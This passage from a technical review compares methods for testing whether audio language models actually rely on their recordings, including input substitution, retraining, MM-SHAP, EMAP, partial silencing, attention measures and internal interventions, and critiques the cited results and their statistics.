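Hooker and Mentch recommend training a new model without the input as one way to avoid extrapolation, because each model then makes predictions only on the kind of data it was trained on. Like any single-input baseline, though, the new model shows how well a model can perform with the remaining input, not how the original model uses its inputs.

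A retrained model can also compensate for a missing input. If the recording and the transcript carry the same evidence, a new model trained without one of them may do as well as before. Hooker and Mentch therefore suggest removing correlated inputs together as well as separately. In the example where either input is enough, only removing both would show that the inputs matter.

SpeechCOMET shows how far the two methods can disagree. With both inputs real it scores 25.8.

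| Input taken away | Replaced in the trained model | New model trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 24.4 | 22.8 or 23.1, depending on the training data |
| Transcript | 8.6 | 20.1 or 17.8, depending on the speech encoder |

A wrong transcript lowers performance by 17.2 points, while training without transcripts lowers it by 5.7 or 8.0. The trained model probably compares each translation with the transcript, so a wrong transcript makes good translations look bad. A model that never had transcripts can learn to judge mainly from the translation, as the two speech-only versions seem to have done.

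The recording's row shows an apparent gain of about 3 points from speech, more than the 1.4 from replacement, but the gain may come from additional text training instead of the recordings. Züfle and colleagues started the combined model from a text model already trained on a large set of rated text translations. When they trained the combined model from scratch, it scored 22.8, the same as the text-only model trained on the same speech-translation data. A fair comparison needs a text-only model trained on both the rated text translations and the speech-translation data.

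A clinic that already runs a model should test it by replacing its inputs. A developer deciding whether recordings are worth the cost of collecting should instead train models with and without them, using the same starting point and several random seeds.

### A better audio score from training on text

Further training on text alone can raise a model's score on an audio benchmark. In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) trained two audio language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. One training set, AVQA, has questions about recordings, and they used it with and without the recordings. The other, ARC-Easy, has written school science questions. They then tested each model on MMAU's 1,000-question subset, with and without the audio.

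| Model | Further training | With audio | Without audio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 65.9% | 49.3% | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVQA with audio | 68.6% | 51.7% | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AVQA, text only | 65.6% | 49.2% | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Science questions, text only | 68.2% | 51.7% | 16.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 52.7% | 30.5% | 22.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | AVQA with audio | 63.2% | 44.6% | 18.6 |
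| Qwen2-Audio | AVQA, text only | 58.8% | 42.4% | 16.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Science questions, text only | 60.2% | 42.2% | 18.0 |

Training on written science questions raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score with audio by 2.3 points, from 65.9% to 68.2%, nearly as much as training with recordings did. Its score without audio rose by 2.4 points, so the gap between the two scores barely changed. A developer who reported only the score with audio could easily present the rise as better listening.

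A change of 2.3 points on 1,000 questions could be due to chance. The 95% margin is about ±2 points if 10% of the outcomes changed and ±2.8 if 20% did. The science questions raised Qwen2-Audio's score by 7.5 points with audio and 11.7 without, and these gains are too large to be explained by chance.

Rouditchenko and colleagues attribute most of Qwen2-Audio's improvement to better reasoning from text, but the model could also have learned to answer in the expected format. The science questions have the same four-option layout as MMAU, and the benchmark's string matching can miss a correct answer with extra words around it. Foo and colleagues used a scoring method that also accepts such answers, and the original Qwen2-Audio scored 63.9% with audio and 38.3% without. These scores are well above the 52.7% and 30.5% in the table, although the two studies may have used different versions of the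 benchmark. Scoring the outputs from before and after training with the same more tolerant method would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

In the last column, removing the audio lowered Qwen2-Audio's score by 18.0 points after the science questions, instead of 22.2. The model could answer more questions from the text, so the audio had become redundant for more of them. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that the model had started to ignore recordings.

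He and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni first on "weak audio-contribution" questions, which models can often answer without sound, and then on "strong" ones. It scored 78.2% on the MMAU subset, compared with 76.4% when the first stage used a mixture. On MMAR it scored lower, with 65.3% against 67.0%. Each benchmark has about 1,000 questions, so either difference could be due to chance.

### What MM-SHAP and EMAP add

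MM-SHAP works from the model's output scores and ignores whether the answer is right, so it can register changes that accuracy misses. Parcalabescu and Frank divide the inputs into small pieces, mask many combinations of them and estimate a Shapley value φ for each piece. They then add up the absolute values for each input. For audio and text, the audio share is

A-SHAP = Σ_audio |φ| / (Σ_audio |φ| + Σ_text |φ|)

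In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) tested two models on the MuChoMusic benchmark by silencing short stretches of the recording, masking pieces of the question and measuring how the scores of the original answer's words changed. Qwen-Audio had an audio share of 0.21 to 0.23 and answered 44% to 47% of the questions correctly, depending on whether the prompt included an example. MU-LLaMA had a higher audio share, 0.47 to 0.50, but answered 30% to 32% correctly.

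A low audio share didn't mean Qwen-Audio ignored the music. When it correctly answered that a piece contained a bell, the parts of the recording that most supported the word "bell" were often those where the bell rang. Morais and Fuentes found the same pattern in other questions about a single sound, but they examined only 13 such questions, mostly chosen from correct answers. When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips instead of choosing an option, its audio share rose to 0.73.

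MU-LLaMA's balanced share is harder to interpret. Its accuracy was not far above guessing, and Sakshi and colleagues had found that replacing the recordings in MMAU with noise barely changed the model's score. The share may still be balanced because MM-SHAP adds up absolute values. If one second of audio raises the answer's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, together they have no net effect, but MM-SHAP counts a contribution of 10. Morais and Fuentes found that MU-LLaMA's negative contributions were as strong as its positive ones. Random errors in the estimates can also inflate the total, because absolute values don't cancel.

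MM-SHAP also assumes that a masked piece is neutral. Morais and Fuentes warn that the best mask for audio is an open question, and silence can change answers even when a question needs no sound. Like any Shapley value, a share can also be the same for different models. The two invented models would both get 0.5 if the tester treated each input as one piece. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) extends the method to speech recognisers that also use video of the speaker, and calculates a separate value for each piece of the output.

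EMAP asks whether a model gains anything from combining its inputs. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, designed it for models that take images and text, but it applies to recordings and transcripts too. The tester runs every transcript with every recording, including all the mismatched pairs. For item i, EMAP then replaces the model's output f with

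f̂(t_i, a_i) = average of f(t_i, a) over all recordings + average of f(t, a_i) over all transcripts − average of f over all pairs

f̂ is the closest approximation to the model f that adds one score for the transcript to another for the recording. If accuracy falls when f̂ replaces f, the model was gaining accuracy from interactions between the two inputs.

Suppose a model outputs 1 (sarcastic) when a line's words and tone disagree, and 0 (sincere) when they agree. If positive and negative words and tones are equally common, the model's output averages 0.5 over words, tones or both, so EMAP gives every line 0.5 and can't detect sarcasm.

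Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on data that require combining image and text. On VQA 2.0, where the same question comes with images that need different answers, it lowered the score of a model called LXMERT from 70.3% to 40.5%. They then tried seven image-and-text tasks, mostly from social media. In six of them, EMAP did essentially as well as the best model that could combine the inputs, and in the seventh it scored 2.4 F1 points lower. A more complex model can therefore beat a simple one on such tasks without gaining from combining the inputs.

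No loss under EMAP can mean several things, however. A model that ignores the recording also shows no loss, so the tester still has to replace each input separately. EMAP can also miss a model's need for both inputs together. For example, a model might raise an alarm only when the words and the voice both suggest distress. If the four combinations are equally common, EMAP gives 0.75 when both suggest distress, 0.25 when only one does and −0.25 when neither does. A threshold of 0.5 reproduces every decision, so EMAP shows no loss even though the model needs both signs to raise an alarm.

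The method also needs the model's output scores and a run for every pairing of audio and text. A test set of 1,000 items requires a million runs, though Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of about 500 items when that is too many. Nearly all of those runs use mismatched pairs, so extrapolation can affect the averages. EMAP suits a fusion classifier with a fixed set of labels, but not an audio language model that answers a different multiple-choice question about each clip. Most pairs would combine a question with a recording it wasn't written for, and option B would mean something different in each question.

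## Checking the result with partial removal and internal measurements

Replacing a whole recording can show that an answer depends on it, but not which part matters. If a clinical model stops answering "distressed" when another caller's recording replaces the original, the cause could be the loss of the first caller's shaking voice or of a child crying in the background. Removing one part of the original clip at a time can show which sound affects the answer. If the model is open, the tester can also measure or change what happens between the audio encoder and the answer.

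### Cutting the clip into fragments

Foo and colleagues cut each clip into N equal pieces, with N from two to five, and ran the model on each piece separately with the same question. Their retention rate is

R_N = average accuracy on single fragments / accuracy on full clips

A rate near 1 means that a fragment is almost as useful as the full clip. The rate is unlikely to be low even if the fragments are useless, because the model can still answer some questions from the text. The share of the gain from audio that a fragment preserves is more informative. For halves, this is (A_half − A_none) / (A_full − A_none). The table gives both figures, calculated from average accuracies over eight models.

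| Questions | Full clip | Half a clip | No audio | Retention rate | Gain from audio kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, speech | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.5% | 86% | 65% |
| MMAU, environmental sounds | 72.8% | 68.3% | 47.2% | 94% | 82% |
| MMAU, music | 65.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% | 98% | 93% |
| MMAU-Pro, environmental sounds | 44.5% | 43.7% | 41.6% | 98% | 72% |

The last two rows have the same retention rate for different reasons. Half a music clip usually contains what the question asks about, whereas audio hardly helps with the MMAU-Pro questions about environmental sounds. If the evidence for every question were in only one half of the clip, the models would keep about 50% of the gain. Speech comes closest to 50%, probably because a spoken detail often occurs only once.

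Foo and colleagues also looked at items that a model got right with the full clip and wrong without audio. They counted an item as needing the whole clip if the model failed on every fragment, and only 3.0% to 4.2% of these items did, depending on the benchmark.

The rule gives a model several chances to guess correctly. A model that guesses independently among four options gets at least one of two fragments right 44% of the time, and at least one of five 76% of the time. The definition leaves open whether the rule covers one value of N or all 14 fragments from the four ways of cutting the clip. If it covers all 14, guessing alone would leave only 1.8% of items classed as needing the whole clip, so a figure of 3.0% to 4.2% would be weak evidence about the audio. Real guesses are less independent, since a model may give the same wrong answer whenever the evidence is missing. A tester can measure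 the effect of luck by applying the same rule to the same number of fragments from another item's recording.

### Silencing the part that should matter

In *Does Location Matter?*, Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026) silenced only the part of a clip most likely to contain a sound that a model had reported. They first asked the model whether clips contained particular sounds and kept the questions it answered "yes". They then used CLAP, a separate program that scores how well audio matches a description, to find the 2- or 4-second window that best matched the named sound. They lowered the volume of that window by 40 or 100 dB and asked the question again. As a control, they silenced a random window of the same length.

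In one clip with laughter, silencing the chosen window lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.905 to 0.133, while silencing a random window left the answer at "yes". The three models differed widely across all clips. The table shows how many of each model's correct "yes" answers became "no" at the stronger of two reported settings.

| Model | Chosen window silenced | Random window silenced |
|---|---|---|
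| Audio Flamingo 3 | 62.5% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.3% | 2.2% |

Part of this difference comes from the answer each model gives by default. Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to 87.1% of the questions, and its average probability of "yes" was still about 0.93 with no audio. Removing a sound therefore rarely changed its answer, and silencing the whole clip changed 10.8% of its correct "yes" answers. Audio Flamingo 3 answered "yes" to 11.0% of the questions, and silencing the whole clip changed all of its correct "yes" answers to "no".

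In the reverse test, Khalooei and Sabokrou added the named sound to clips for which Qwen2-Audio had correctly answered "no", and 73.1% of the answers became "yes". The model does respond to these sounds, but a test that only removes them mostly misses this response. Testers who use yes-or-no questions should therefore try both adding and removing the sound.

A small effect can also mean that CLAP chose the wrong window. To check, Khalooei and Sabokrou inserted sounds at known positions and kept the clips for which Qwen2-Audio answered "yes". Silencing the true position changed 16.8% of the answers, compared with 10.5% for CLAP's choice and 3.1% for a random window. In a quarter of these clips, CLAP's window missed the sound completely. CLAP's errors therefore explain part of the small effect, but most answers stayed the same even when the inserted sound was silenced.

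The two windows must be equally long, because longer silences lower the probability of "yes" more. Khalooei and Sabokrou fitted a straight line to the results for random windows and extended it to the full length of the clip. For Qwen2-Audio, the line predicted an average fall in probability of 0.067, close to the actual fall of 0.071. They call the larger effect of whole-clip silence a duration artefact, but a longer random window is also more likely to cover the sound in question, so some of the effect comes from removing evidence.

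A model can also use the right part of a clip and still answer wrongly. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 10-second scenes from separate sounds, so they knew when each sound occurred. They silenced many combinations of short windows, calculated a Shapley value for each window, and checked whether the sounds relevant to the question had more influence per second than the clip as a whole. These sounds did have more influence in most of the errors that five models made. Questions about the order and number of sounds were the hardest. The threshold is low, since influence scattered at random over the clip would often pass it, but the result suggests that not every wrong answer is a failure to use the audio.

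### Separating speech from background sound

Fragments and windows divide a clip by time, so they can't separate sounds that overlap. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* includes a test that divides clips by type of sound. It masks either the speech or the background sound in clips from JASCO, a dataset whose questions require both. A language model then compares each answer with a reference answer and classifies the reasoning as based on speech, background sound or both.

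Masking either the speech or the background sound made the answers of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni worse. Masking the background lowered the scores more, even though the judge found that the models' reasoning drew mostly on speech. The study suggests that the models can invent details more easily from the spoken context than from background sound. Alternatively, the judge may have measured what the reasoning mentions, which may not be what determined the answer.

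The same study masked chunks spread across whole clips from other datasets. Performance stayed roughly stable until the masks covered more than 60% of the clip. This fits the fragment results, because scattered masks leave some of any long or repeated sound intact. When the masks covered everything, Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning on MMAU still scored 3.65 out of 5 for similarity to its reasoning with the unmasked clip, and Qwen2.5-Omni's scored 3.39. Some of that similarity could come from restating the question, so the score alone doesn't measure how much the models invented.

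### What attention to audio can establish

In each layer of a language model, the vector at one position takes in information from earlier positions. Attention weights set how much comes from each. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads, and the weights in each set add up to 1. The sum of the weights on the audio vectors is the share of attention that goes to the recording, but it may not show how much the model relies on the recording.

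That share shows where the model takes information from, but not whether the information affects the answer. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) had Audio Flamingo 3 describe 495 clips and compared the real sounds in its descriptions with the invented ones. Total attention to audio was about the same for both, although it sometimes fell at different points in the recording. In one clip, the model correctly described flowing water but invented a bleating goat. Silencing the ten audio positions with the most attention for the goat removed both the goat and the water from the description.

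Audio's share of attention also depends on which layers the tester includes. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that, in models that also take video, audio received 40% to 50% of attention in the first few layers and almost none in later ones. An average over all layers would hide this drop.

Even the ranking of moments within a clip may depend little on the question. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) used only the encoder's output to predict which audio vectors would receive the most attention. The prediction worked for all seven models in the main test, but not for two other models, both Qwen-Audio. The encoder has no access to the question, so a peak in attention may mark a moment that would receive attention whatever the tester asked.

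Attention to audio in selected heads can be more informative than the total. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, picked 20 of the 1,024 heads in each of two Qwen-based models because their attention to audio best predicted whether the answer was correct. On separate test items, the combined score from these heads was higher for those where replacing the recording with silence changed the answer. The score therefore gives some information about reliance, but a tester needs the silence test to establish that it does.

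### Attention and substitution tests on the same model

Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Escape the Language Prior*, measured both attention and the effect of replacing the audio. They used a method called MAPO to train Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering. MAPO gives extra weight to words whose prediction changes most when the model has the audio, and penalises low attention to audio late in the reasoning. Because the training targets attention directly, higher attention afterwards is not independent evidence that the model relies on the audio.

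Attention to audio also falls for a trivial reason as a response gets longer, since more written words compete for it. Xiao and colleagues correct for this by comparing attention per vector:

q = log [ (m / K_a) / ((1 − m) / K_n) ]

Here m is the share of attention on audio, K_a is the number of audio vectors and K_n is the number of other vectors. When the original model moved from describing the clip to reasoning about the question, q fell by 0.313, so attention per audio vector fell by about 27% relative to the rest. With MAPO, q rose by 0.033. The uncorrected share fell by similar amounts in both models.

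A fall in attention to the recording can be harmless if the model has already written down what it needs from it. Xiao and colleagues tested this by giving the original model the first part of its own response and having it continue with or without the audio. Removing the audio lowered accuracy by 17 points after a quarter of the response and by 6 points after half, so the written text replaced much of the recording's contribution, but not all of it.

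The substitution tests compared MAPO with a version trained by GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each question set below has 200 items. The "audio-essential" sets contain only questions that the base Qwen3-Omni model got wrong without audio.

| Questions | Model | Real audio | Silence | Another recording | No audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, random | MAPO | 71.5% | 45.5% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
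| MMAU, random | GRPO | 70.0% | 46.0% | 43.5% | 52.0% |
| MMAU, audio-essential | MAPO | 67.0% | 17.0% | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| MMAU, audio-essential | GRPO | 60.0% | 21.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| MMSU, random | MAPO | 68.0% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| MMSU, random | GRPO | 60.0% | 37.5% | 34.5% | 37.0% |
| MMSU, audio-essential | MAPO | 47.0% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 5.0% |
| MMSU, audio-essential | GRPO | 44.0% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 9.0% |

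MAPO loses more than GRPO in every comparison, by 10 to 15 points on the audio-essential MMAU questions. But the audio-essential sets are biased because Xiao and colleagues selected the questions using the base model's failures with no audio. On the audio-essential MMSU questions, MAPO scores 20 points lower with no audio than with silence, while on the random MMSU questions it scores about the same in both conditions.

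This selection can also favour one model over the other. Both come from the Qwen3-Omni family, and without audio, the one that still gives more of the base model's answers will get more of these questions wrong. Removing the audio will then lower its score more, even if it uses the recordings no better than the other model does. Selecting questions with an unrelated model would reduce this problem.

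On the random sets, which avoid this problem, MAPO's extra loss is 2.0 to 6.5 points on MMAU and 7.0 to 9.5 on MMSU. If the two models' losses differ on 30% of the 200 questions, the 95% margin is about ±7.6 points, so the MMAU differences could be due to chance. The behavioural results agree with the attention measurements but are much less certain.

Xiao and colleagues also used attention to decide which parts of a recording to mask. When they masked half of each recording, the MAPO model scored 70.7% with the parts that got the most attention masked, 77.6% with random parts masked and 84.6% with the parts that got the least attention masked. This is better evidence than attention alone, because it shows how the answers change when those parts are masked. When they masked only 5% of the recording, the three scores were within 2 points of each other.

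### Changing the model instead of the recording

Researchers can keep the original recording and change the model's internal vectors to vary how much information from the recording passes through the model. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching, one word of the prompt at a time, to find where the model combines sound and text.

Cho and colleagues instead blocked attention between chosen parts of the input in the two models whose reliance on audio they had measured with silence and mismatched recordings. Blocking attention from the answer options to the audio lowered the probability of the correct answer, mainly when applied in the early and middle layers, both before and after training. Blocking attention from the final answer to the options had little effect before training but a clear effect afterwards. Audio information was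 therefore already reaching the options before training, and training mainly strengthened its effect on the final choice.

That second result needs careful interpretation because it combines opposing effects. In Qwen2-Audio, blocking only the correct option lowered the probability of the right answer even before training, and blocking only the wrong options raised it. These effects largely cancelled when all the options were blocked together, as gains and losses can in an accuracy score.

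Huang and colleagues amplified part of the audio signal instead of blocking it. They compared how strongly each neuron in the audio encoder responded to the real clip and to noise. They then multiplied the output of the 50 or 200 neurons with the largest difference by 12 or 16, depending on the model. An encoder of this type has 163,840 neurons. The test questions ask about the voice in clips whose words suggest a different answer. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how often the models were right when they did not follow the words.

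| Model | Correct | Follows the words | Correct among the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 13.1% → 38.8% | 75.5% → 40.5% | 53% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.6% → 29.0% | 76.9% → 48.1% | 33% → 56% |
| Kimi-Audio | 21.2% → 30.9% | 64.0% → 43.0% | 59% → 54% |

Random guessing would score about 27.5% on this test, so an intervention that merely stopped a model from following the words could raise its accuracy. The last column helps rule this out for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, which chose the correct answer more often among the options that the words did not suggest. Kimi-Audio did not, and its accuracy on emotion fell from 83.5% to 18.0%, so its gain may come mostly from disruption.

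Amplifying the same number of random neurons barely helped the first two models and raised Kimi-Audio's accuracy by 3.4 points. Amplifying a whole layer made almost no difference to any of the models. The choice of replacement also mattered little here, since choosing the neurons by comparison with silence instead of noise gave similar results. The experiment shows that the encoders of at least two models contain information about the voice that the rest of the model can use when the chosen neurons are amplified. It doesn't show that the unmodified models rely on this information, and their low scores suggest that they mostly don't.

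*Selective Listening* (Sun, Xu and Dou, 2026) gave four models written questions with irrelevant sounds or speech and reduced the output of one late layer of the audio encoder to between 10% and 25% of its normal strength. On one set of general knowledge questions with environmental sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy stayed at about 67.6%, but its influence rate, the share of answers that changed when audio was added, fell from 11.8% to 9.2%. The rate fell in all 16 combinations of model, questions and sound, though four of the falls were not statistically significant.

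Weakening the audio signal left most of its influence in place. Some of that influence may have come through the weakened signal or from the mere presence of an audio input. The right answers that irrelevant audio turned wrong tended to be ones the model had only narrowly preferred without audio. The audio signal in the late layers was about as strong for these answers as for those that stayed the same. A high influence rate can therefore reflect how uncertain a model is as well as how strongly the audio acts on it.

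The same layer is essential for tasks that require sound. Weakening it all the time raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's word error rate in speech recognition from 17.7% to 98.6%. Sun, Xu and Dou avoid this by weakening it only when the instruction isn't about audio, which leaves speech recognition unchanged.

### When behaviour and internal evidence disagree

Researchers can test whether a clinical model uses sound to assign distress labels by swapping the caller's recording, or by keeping the original recording and blocking the audio vectors. A swapped recording may mislead the model, while blocking connections may put it in an unusual state. Because these side effects differ, if both methods change the same labels and blocking an equal number of random connections doesn't, the model most likely relied on the original sound for those labels.

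If swapping the recording doesn't change the model's output, but its internal vectors clearly encode the tremor, the tester should repeat the swap without the transcript. High attention to the audio wouldn't settle whether the model relies on the sound, since Sun, Lv and colleagues found equally high attention for sounds that weren't there.

The opposite disagreement, where swapping the recording changes many labels but blocking the audio does not, is harder to resolve. The new recording may be disturbing the model, or the tester may have blocked the wrong route. In the models that Cho and colleagues studied, audio information affected the answer partly through the answer options, so cutting only the direct connection from the audio to the final answer could leave that route open. Blocking every route from the audio, one group of layers at a time, would test whether the tester had missed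 one.

A repeatable change in the answers counts as reliance whatever the internal measurements show, because reliance is defined by that change. The measurements can help explain the change and suggest what to test next. They aren't available for a closed commercial model, but the tester can still remove part of the audio. For example, the tester can silence the second of a call in which the caller's voice shakes, separately silence another second of the same call, and compare the answers.
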